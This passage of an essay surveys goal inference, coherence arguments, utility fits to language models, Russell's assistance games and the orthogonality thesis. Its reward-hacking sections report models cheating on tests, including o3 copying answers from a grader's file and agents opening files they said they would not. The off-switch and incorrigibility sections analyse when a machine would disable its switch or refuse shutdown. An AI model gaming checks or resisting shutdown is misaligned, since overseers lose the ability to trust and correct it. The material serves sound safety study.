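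An accurate account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include the person's errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce the size of each of these effects. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the accurate account is longer but do not prove it. If they are right, a preference for simple explanations leads the observer away from the person's real goals.

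People nevertheless judge one another's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. The result concerns only inference from behaviour, and an engineer can also examine the mechanism. For example, an engineer who opens a thermostat can read the setpoint instead of inferring it from the temperature of the house.

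### Sure losses

Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents must be maximizers in a more substantial sense. According to these arguments, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility can accept a series of trades that leads to a loss it could have avoided for certain. Circular preferences are the simplest case, but violating the independence axiom can have the same result.

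Suppose an agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. It also prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Like the choices Allais described, these preferences violate independence. A trader can exploit them with a draw from 100 tickets:

1. The agent starts with a claim to $2,400 if the draw picks one of tickets 1 to 34. It pays $1 to swap this for a claim to $2,500 if the draw picks one of tickets 1 to 33.
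2. The trader draws a ticket and announces only whether it is one of the first 34. If it isn't, the agent gets nothing and has lost $1.
3. If it is, the agent has a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. It pays another $1 to swap this for $2,400 for certain, and ends up with $2,398.

The agent would have had $1 or $2 more if it had refused both trades, whichever ticket came up. An agent that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first, so the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs versions of the argument that also work against agents that plan ahead.

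Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that these arguments apply only to an agent that already has preferences. He points out in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) that a program, however intelligent, can select actions because someone programmed it to, without rating their consequences. The twitching device loses nothing to the trader, because it never trades. Even the agent that paid $2 made a mistake only if it wanted the money. If it enjoys swapping tickets, the $2 bought something it wanted, and a utility function over complete histories can represent that preference.

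Shah still thinks a superintelligent system would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. That is a prediction about what people will build, and they could decide to build something else. One reader replied that competition may lead developers who try alternatives to build something close to goal-directed agents anyway.

### Preferences with gaps

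Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, made a narrower objection in the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow a strategy worse than another available to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes that preferences are complete and doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

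The town council that couldn't rank a hospital wing against a concert hall seems easy to exploit. Suppose it has plans for a wing with the better waiting room. It has no preference between that wing and the hall, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between the hall and the plain wing, so it may swap again. The council now has the plain wing, which it considers worse than the one it started with.

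Thornley answers with a rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The council can still swap the better wing for the hall, but it then refuses the plain wing. It avoids the loss and still doesn't rank the hall against either wing.

Gustafsson's case for completeness relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. Thornley's rule violates this principle because it takes previously rejected options into account. But a money pump argument is meant to persuade by showing that the agent suffers a loss, and an agent that follows the rule doesn't suffer one. John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply in the 2023 essay *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that agents with gaps in their preferences often have a reason to fill them. Suppose the council judges plans by health and by culture and keeps what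 it has whenever the two conflict. A coin toss will decide whether it is offered 3 more points of health for 1 point of culture, or 3 more of culture for 1 of health. It would refuse either offer, but if it commits beforehand to accept whichever comes, it expects to gain 1 point on each measure.

This reply shows that a gap can leave an agent worse off, but not that every gap does. The council has no similar reason to settle the original choice between the hall and the wing, because no such bargain is available there.

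### Descriptions that predict

An observer who takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what serves them. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can often predict its move without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett contrasted this with a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. That description does not improve anyone's predictions, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move.

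Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this contrast into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each kind of description is, given the system's behaviour. They illustrate the method with objects moving around a small grid.

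In a simplified version of the test, an object on a grid of 64 squares takes ten steps without revisiting a square, each in the one direction out of four that leads most directly to a charger. If the object is a device with an unknown fixed response to each square, the probability of those ten steps is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If it is an agent that has one of the 64 squares as its target and moves the right way 90 per cent of the time, the probability is at least 1/64 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0054. The behaviour is more than 5,700 times as likely under the agent description.

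By contrast, an object that circles the same four squares forever is better described as a device than as something pursuing a goal. After one circuit, the device description predicts every later step, but only half the steps bring the object closer to any given target. Describing the twitching device as having a goal doesn't help either, because listing its coin tosses takes as much information in a reward as in a schedule.

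The result depends on which goals the observer includes. If "keep circling" were on the list, the circling object could count as an agent. The calculation also assumes that agents usually move towards their targets, so its hypotheses don't include an agent that has a target but is bad at reaching it, like the incompetent coffee lover.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. Their predictor chooses actions with higher expected utility more often, and a number β sets how much more often. The score is roughly

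the highest value, over all β, of E[log₂ P_β(action) − log₂(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. Suppose a robot can see each morning whether its charger is behind the left door or the right one, and each is equally likely. For the goal of reaching the charger, four robots would score as follows:

| Robot | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the charger | 1 |
| Goes to the charger 90 per cent of the time | 0.53 |
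| Tosses a coin | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |

The second score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5). The robot that always goes left would score 1 if the goal were to be behind the left door, so a score is always relative to a goal or set of goals. MacDermott and colleagues let the user name the variables that the utility may depend on. The twitching device scores 0 if the user names the temperature of the room, which twitching doesn't affect, but it gets the maximum score if the utility may depend on the twitches and their times.

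### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function fits language models' choices, using 500 outcomes described in words, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the formula

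P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should prefer the first about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

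Unlike the twitching device's reward, these utilities have content, because they predict answers that the researchers did not use to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased them and relabelled the options, and the utilities of the two models they checked stayed highly correlated across these superficial changes.

Changing the available answers had a much larger effect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries and added a "no preference" option. The model chose it for every pair. When they removed the option, unequal values reappeared. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that only a forced choice reveals, or it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that the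 ten-to-one exchange rate depends on how researchers ask the question.

A model's choices also depend on the task it is doing when asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. When writing school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for none of them when writing news articles or Reddit posts, or when it had no task.

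In a related test with one model, changing the context significantly changed the ranking of countries in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 10 per cent. Other preferences seem to carry over between settings. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that models' scores on a survey about risk predicted their choices in dilemmas, even when the prompts changed.

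Mazeika and colleagues asked only for stated preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles, and the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 when the tasks were Quora questions. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. Without them the correlation was −0.60, and for a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Whether to exclude these models depends on what their habit means. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always answering "A". GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Wang and colleagues count such habits as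 incoherence whatever their cause.

Choices also depend on beliefs, so in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, to decide whether to diagnose it. A model that diagnoses the disease whenever its estimate exceeds 20 per cent is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. Many models made this kind of trade-off fairly consistently, but they were poor at describing it and at adopting a different one on request.

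A utility function that predicts a model's choices may still fail to predict how hard the model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 77 per cent of the time.

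The models did worse work when the prize was funding for a harmful cause than when there was no sponsor, so they responded to some promised consequences, and doubt alone about whether the sponsor would pay doesn't explain the results. One could still fit a utility function to all of these results by letting the outcomes count only when a model is asked to choose between them. But one would have learned about that exception from the experiment, just as someone had to know the twitching device's schedule before writing its reward.

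## Russell's critique and machines uncertain of their objective

Researchers who fit a utility function to a language model are looking for an objective that nobody wrote down. In most AI research, people instead state an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that defined the rational agent this way, calls this the standard model of AI. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that the model is a mistake and that machines should serve people's objectives without assuming they know what those objectives are.

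### A definition borrowed from people

Russell traces the mistake to the definition of intelligence. It makes sense to call people intelligent if they achieve their objectives, because the objectives are already theirs. A machine has no objectives of its own, so applying the definition to machines requires people to state what they want and transfer it to the machine. They can do this for Go, where the rules define winning, but Russell thinks they have very little chance of doing it completely and correctly outside the laboratory.

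He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food. Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960. Russell adds that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two. A capable machine with a fixed objective might prevent such a correction, because switching it off or changing its objective would make the original objective harder to achieve.

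In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers expected that an agent seeking points would also race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, a strategy that a less capable agent might never have discovered. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

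### A small error with the worst result

Even a slightly wrong reward can cause this kind of failure. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analysed rewards that give some credit for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Their example has three states, which could represent a music fan's days.

Suppose a machine plans the fan's days. A day at home is worth 0 to the fan, a day queueing for a concert −1, and a day at a concert 100. If the machine looks out for concerts, the fan repeats a cycle of, on average, 98 days at home, one in a queue and one at the concert. Each cycle is worth 99, or 0.99 a day.

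Suppose the designer gets every reward right except that queueing earns 5. By this measure, going to concerts earns an average of 1.05 a day, while staying in the queue forever earns 5. The machine therefore keeps the fan in the queue and lets everyone else go in. This is worth −1 a day to the fan, the worst average possible. The fan would be better off with a machine that tossed a coin each day to decide whether to move on than with this perfect maximizer of a slightly wrong reward, because the fan would still get to some concerts, for an average of about 0.49 a day.

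Marklund and colleagues proved that in their example, confusing means with ends even slightly leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to. They also showed that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices makes this error. The fan chooses the queue over staying at home, so a method that doesn't account for the fan's reasons counts queueing as something the fan likes. The proof covers only this simple world, though the same conditions could easily arise elsewhere.

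### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. How often models do it depends heavily on the test. According to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suggested that hacking was easier in the second set because the model could see the whole scoring function. Those tasks may also have been harder.

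In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete either honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one, the model had to search a large log for certain records, and o3 copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. The rate of such exploits ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. It was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model but mainly by imitating examples. The two models' training differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Closing off the shortcuts reduced exploits by 88 per cent without reducing success on the tasks, but designers can close off only the shortcuts that somebody has noticed.

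*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on ten kinds of task. In each, common sense called for honest work, but the researchers had left an opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken while a file containing the coordinates was within reach. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Telling agents "Don't cheat!" or asking for their own work often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next action.

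On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and were less likely to cheat when they found one. This fits Russell's claim that a flawed objective does more harm as machines become more capable. But the large differences among the newer agents suggest that ability isn't the only factor. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns against pooling rates from different tests and does not infer a general effect of scale from them. The rates in *CheatBench* come from situations designed to tempt the agents, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

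### An assumption nobody defends

One reviewer of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* doubted that the "standard model" deserved its name, since few people seemed to be defending it. Rohin Shah replied that the name describes what AI algorithms assume. Algorithms for search, logic, constraint satisfaction and reinforcement learning nearly all start from some specification of the goal, because that is how people do AI research, though nobody deliberately chose it as a doctrine. The one exception Shah knew of was human–robot interaction, where researchers had grappled with objectives that are hard to write down.

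If Shah is right, researchers would have to rebuild their algorithms without the assumption, because Russell's argument alone can't change the field. Russell calls for this rebuilding, area by area.

### Three principles and a game

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles for a new kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
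3. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour, which includes requests, commands and inaction as well as choices.

Assistance games express these principles mathematically. In the definition given by *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

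The machine resembles Dewey's value learners, but its evidence comes from another player, who can adapt to it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games. In the paper's larger examples, the person acted partly to teach the machine, which served the person better because it interpreted those actions as lessons.

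Uncertainty about θ matters only if the machine can learn more. If the greenhouse robot could never find out whether its owner preferred tomatoes or flowers, it would maximize the average of the two rewards, as if that average were a fixed objective.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used an assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action but isn't sure how much the action is worth to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. Switching the machine off is worth 0 to the person.

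Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the person knows which case applies and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The machine therefore waits, without any built-in rule about obedience or off switches, because it expects the person to stop it only when stopping is better.

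Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time in either case. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8

This is less than 7, so the machine acts without waiting, even if it has to disable the switch to do so. With these payoffs, it waits only if the person's error rate is below about 18 per cent. The limit depends on how confident the machine is:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which it waits |
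|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. A machine never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and it does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain of the person's preferences defers only if the person never errs. A machine should not always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

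The kind of error also matters. In one of their models, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If such a person wrongly stops a +10 action 20 per cent of the time, the model implies that they wrongly allow a −20 action only about 6 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.08, so the machine waits after all.

Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the machine assigns the action a 60 per cent chance of being good when the true figure is 90 per cent. If the person errs half the time, the machine will switch itself off and earn nothing, although acting would have earned 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide for itself.

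### When the machine's starting beliefs are wrong

These results assume that the machine's initial beliefs are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a game to show what can happen if they aren't. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which case applies and can advise the machine. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the machine value the risky action at 2 or 54.

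A machine with the sign error rates the risky action as better in both cases, so it has no reason to follow the person's advice even if it interprets that advice perfectly. If the person then tells it to shut down, it keeps running, because it estimates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. There is a 5 per cent chance that the machine has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which reduces the game's expected value by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in any other case, so the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does. Carey notes that a wrong prior, meaning wrong initial probabilities for what the person wants, could cause the same problem.

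Sign errors happen, as Ziegler and colleagues found with GPT-2. A defender of assistance games can fairly reply that such an error would also ruin a machine with a fixed objective, and that uncertainty still helps with any mistake the machine considers possible. But because uncertainty helps only with those mistakes, it can't replace an off switch that works regardless of the machine's beliefs. When Carey hard-coded the machine to obey the shutdown command, the person could get an expected value of 0.9, but this protection failed if the machine could avoid situations where the command was available.

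### Learning what someone wants to build

The machine also has to allow for people's mistakes when it infers what they want. In Russell's example, it shouldn't conclude that a chess player who blundered wanted to lose.

Even a perfectly rational choice may reveal little about a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling", which appears when every action that suits one goal also suits another. Suppose a vegetarian always chooses lentils over beef, while someone who eats everything chooses either with equal probability. If a machine starts by giving the two types equal probability, seeing a guest choose lentils once raises the probability that the guest is vegetarian only to two-thirds. The guest could remove the doubt by telling the machine what they eat, which is one reason to treat the person as a player who can teach the machine.

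For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with a small number of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

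A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, apparently because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and used a separate search procedure to plan actions from these predictions. They trained the assistant with a simulated person who combined planning with habits learned from recordings of five people.

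With this simulated builder, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and saved the builder about 65 of 245 actions. Real people also needed fewer actions with its help. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

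The experiment shows that a machine can help without being given the goal, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But the designers still chose to define a goal as a fixed arrangement of blocks, and they trained the assistant on examples of houses. They suggest training language models similarly, with a hidden task for each conversation and a second model to judge whether the assistant has completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, but it would also depend on the judge's standard of success.

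### Preferences or the standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that machines should aim to satisfy preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, revise them over time and often have no preference between very different options. It also objects that expected utility theory is neutral about which preferences are acceptable. It proposes instead that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

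Suppose a user wants help frightening a neighbour into moving away. A machine that served only the user's preferences would help, but a good assistant would refuse. Russell could reply that the neighbour's preferences count too, and that people also have preferences about how others are treated. But if the user wanted this badly enough, a machine that adds up preferences might still help, whereas the standards of an assistant's role could rule out helping regardless.

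Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify a problem with giving an assistant a separate reward for each task. If it earns an average of 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.6 on hard ones, and maximizes its total reward, it has an incentive to steer users towards easy requests. They suggest giving it no preference between different sequences of tasks, so that it tries to do each task well but not to influence which tasks it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and that uncertainty about the utility function may also help prevent such incentives.

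Their proposal has a similar problem with choosing an objective. People disagree about what a good assistant should do, and the agreed standards would depend on who negotiated them.

### Machines that judge ends

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) think Russell made a useful change but didn't go far enough. His machines reason about ends only by working out what people want, so they would pursue something pointless if people wanted it. Wright and Sparks argue that a machine is not really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do, so it should be able to judge for itself which ends are good.

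Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligent". A machine that pursues a pointless end very effectively can do just as much harm whether or not people call it intelligent. The proposal to build machines that judge ends is more substantial, but the off-switch game shows its risk. A machine that became 99 per cent sure that its plan was good would ignore anyone it expected to be wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time, even if the machine's moral reasoning was mistaken. Wright and Sparks agree that uncertainty about ends is essential, and they expect an account based on reasons to explain what kind of uncertainty a machine needs. Designers would still have to decide what the machine should treat as a good reason, and philosophers disagree about that at least as much as they do about preferences.

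### Whose preferences

Russell's model moves most of the arbitrary choice of an objective from the designer to the people the machine serves, but doesn't remove it. This is an improvement if the designer would otherwise have to guess what those people want. They can correct an assistant that misunderstands them, but a machine that treats its reward as certain has no reason to accept that the reward is wrong.

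The designer still has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to Anna and 1 to Ben, and another is worth 5 to each. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for whoever gets less. Even a machine that knew everything Anna and Ben each want for themselves would need a rule for choosing between the plans. Russell lists this among the open problems, along with what to do about the preferences of evil people. People's preferences also change, so a machine would need to know whether to serve the preferences someone has today or those they will have in ten years. It might also influence those preferences, like the greenhouse robot that neglected the flowers until its owner lost interest.

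The mathematics of assistance games works for any θ, including a harmful one, and uncertainty by itself doesn't make a machine defer. Suppose a machine's objective is the opposite of the person's, and an action is worth −10 to the person with probability 0.9 and +20 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 for the machine. If it waits, a person who judges perfectly will allow the action only when it helps them, so waiting is worth 0.1 × −20 = −2 to the machine. The machine would therefore disable the switch, even though it is exactly as uncertain as the machine in the original game.

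## From a neutral formalism to the orthogonality thesis

Expected utility, reward, AIXI and assistance games all leave the objective open. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about minds, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. The name treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph where almost every point is a possible agent. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

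The thesis is a premise in a common argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. If a machine's intelligence reveals almost nothing about its goals, nobody can assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind. How much support the thesis gets from formal models depends on which of these claims is at issue:

- The formal models admit almost any objective.
- An intelligent agent with almost any final goal could exist.
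- People could build such an agent at no great extra cost.
- The agents that training produces will have goals unrelated to their intelligence.

Bostrom defended the claim about which agents could exist. He explained in a footnote that he meant logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a switch from this modest claim to a stronger one, which it says makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments warrant.

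### Skill without good ends

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit, for example, imagined a man who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

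A very intelligent agent might discover moral truths, and knowing them might change what it wants. Hume denied that a belief alone can move anyone to act, and if he was right, the discovery alone would not change what the agent wants. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have another desire strong enough to override the moral one, or it might plan very well without ever acquiring the moral beliefs.

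Bostrom notes some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". It fails for an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, and for one whose goal would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence. This includes impossible goals, such as refuting a basic rule of logic, since an agent can still try to achieve them.

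### Five steps from the models to the thesis

An argument from the formal models to the thesis might go as follows:

1. The theory of rational choice accepts any utility function over outcomes.
2. For each utility function, there is an ideal agent that maximizes it.
3. All these ideal agents use the same method, which is to predict the results of each action, score them and choose the best.
4. Real machines can combine a good version of this method with almost any utility function.
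5. Intelligence is skill at this method.

The theory accepts almost any utility function. Its axioms govern how preferences fit together, and Markov rewards rule out some other goals, but neither restriction excludes the goal of counting grains of sand. Ideal agents also exist for most of these functions, at least as mathematical objects, and Wyeth and Hutter proved this for every continuous one. But nobody can build AIXI, so their proof doesn't show that a corresponding machine could exist.

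Ideal agents share a method because their definition makes the utility function a separate term. Armstrong observes that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for an AI built this way, since its programmers can replace the utility function with any other. Brains and many neural networks have no such separate part, so the argument depends mostly on step 4, the move from ideal agents to real machines.

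To support that move, Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI that has some goal G. Such an agent could not exist, but it designs a machine that could, and that would pursue G in the real world as effectively as possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore believe that for some goals even this agent would fail to design such a machine, as would a human society that spent a million years trying.

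This makes the thesis hard to deny but doesn't quite prove it, because the best machine for achieving G need not have G as its goal. Sorg and colleagues found that a simulated bird with a poor memory ate the most worms when its reward depended mainly on variety, so a super-agent whose goal was to have worms eaten would build that bird. Armstrong informally counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that test the bird's goal might still be to eat worms. The best machine for G also need not be intelligent, since a rock is as good as anything if G is to lie still.

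Armstrong's argument about oracles avoids both problems. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connected it to a less intelligent agent with goal G, the agent could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G. The combined system would pursue G with superhuman foresight. Even if a truly intelligent oracle would refuse to help with bad goals, it would have to know which actions would do harm in order to avoid them, and a different agent could use the same knowledge to cause harm. The argument is good evidence that intelligent agents with very different goals could exist, and it doesn't depend on a utility function being a separate part of the machine.

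### Is the thesis true by definition?

The argument may look circular, because defining intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals one has seems to make it independent of those goals by definition.

The charge is fair if someone cites the formal models as evidence that minds separate skill from goals. The models have a separate place for the objective because their inventors gave them one, as Legg and Hutter did when they put the goal in the environment. But the definition alone doesn't make the thesis true, because the thesis is about how minds can work. If we define strength as the ability to lift heavy weights, the definition doesn't mention patience, yet all strong people might be patient because impatient people give up training. Similarly, all excellent planners might share certain goals, perhaps because only curious agents learn enough about the world to plan well.

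### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at pursuing a given goal but argue that it can't support the usual case that AI threatens human survival. That case assumes, first, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control and, second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise concerns general intelligence like that of humans, who can reflect on their goals and revise them, while the second concerns only skill at pursuing a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

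Müller and Cannon then ask whether one meaning of "intelligence" could work in both premises. A program that only chooses chess moves never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that more electricity or a dead opponent would help it win. But a machine that can consider the wider situation should also be able to ask whether winning matters, as an adult does when letting a child win. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that can work out that it should kill everyone to improve its chances, yet supposedly can't reach the thought that some things are more important than Go, and they call this limit arbitrary.

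In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that means–end skill is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone is bad without accepting that it is. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the claim is false, and more intelligent agents are less likely to believe false claims. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the program can accept the claim and still have no reason to care.

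Reflection would not usually change the program's goal either. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

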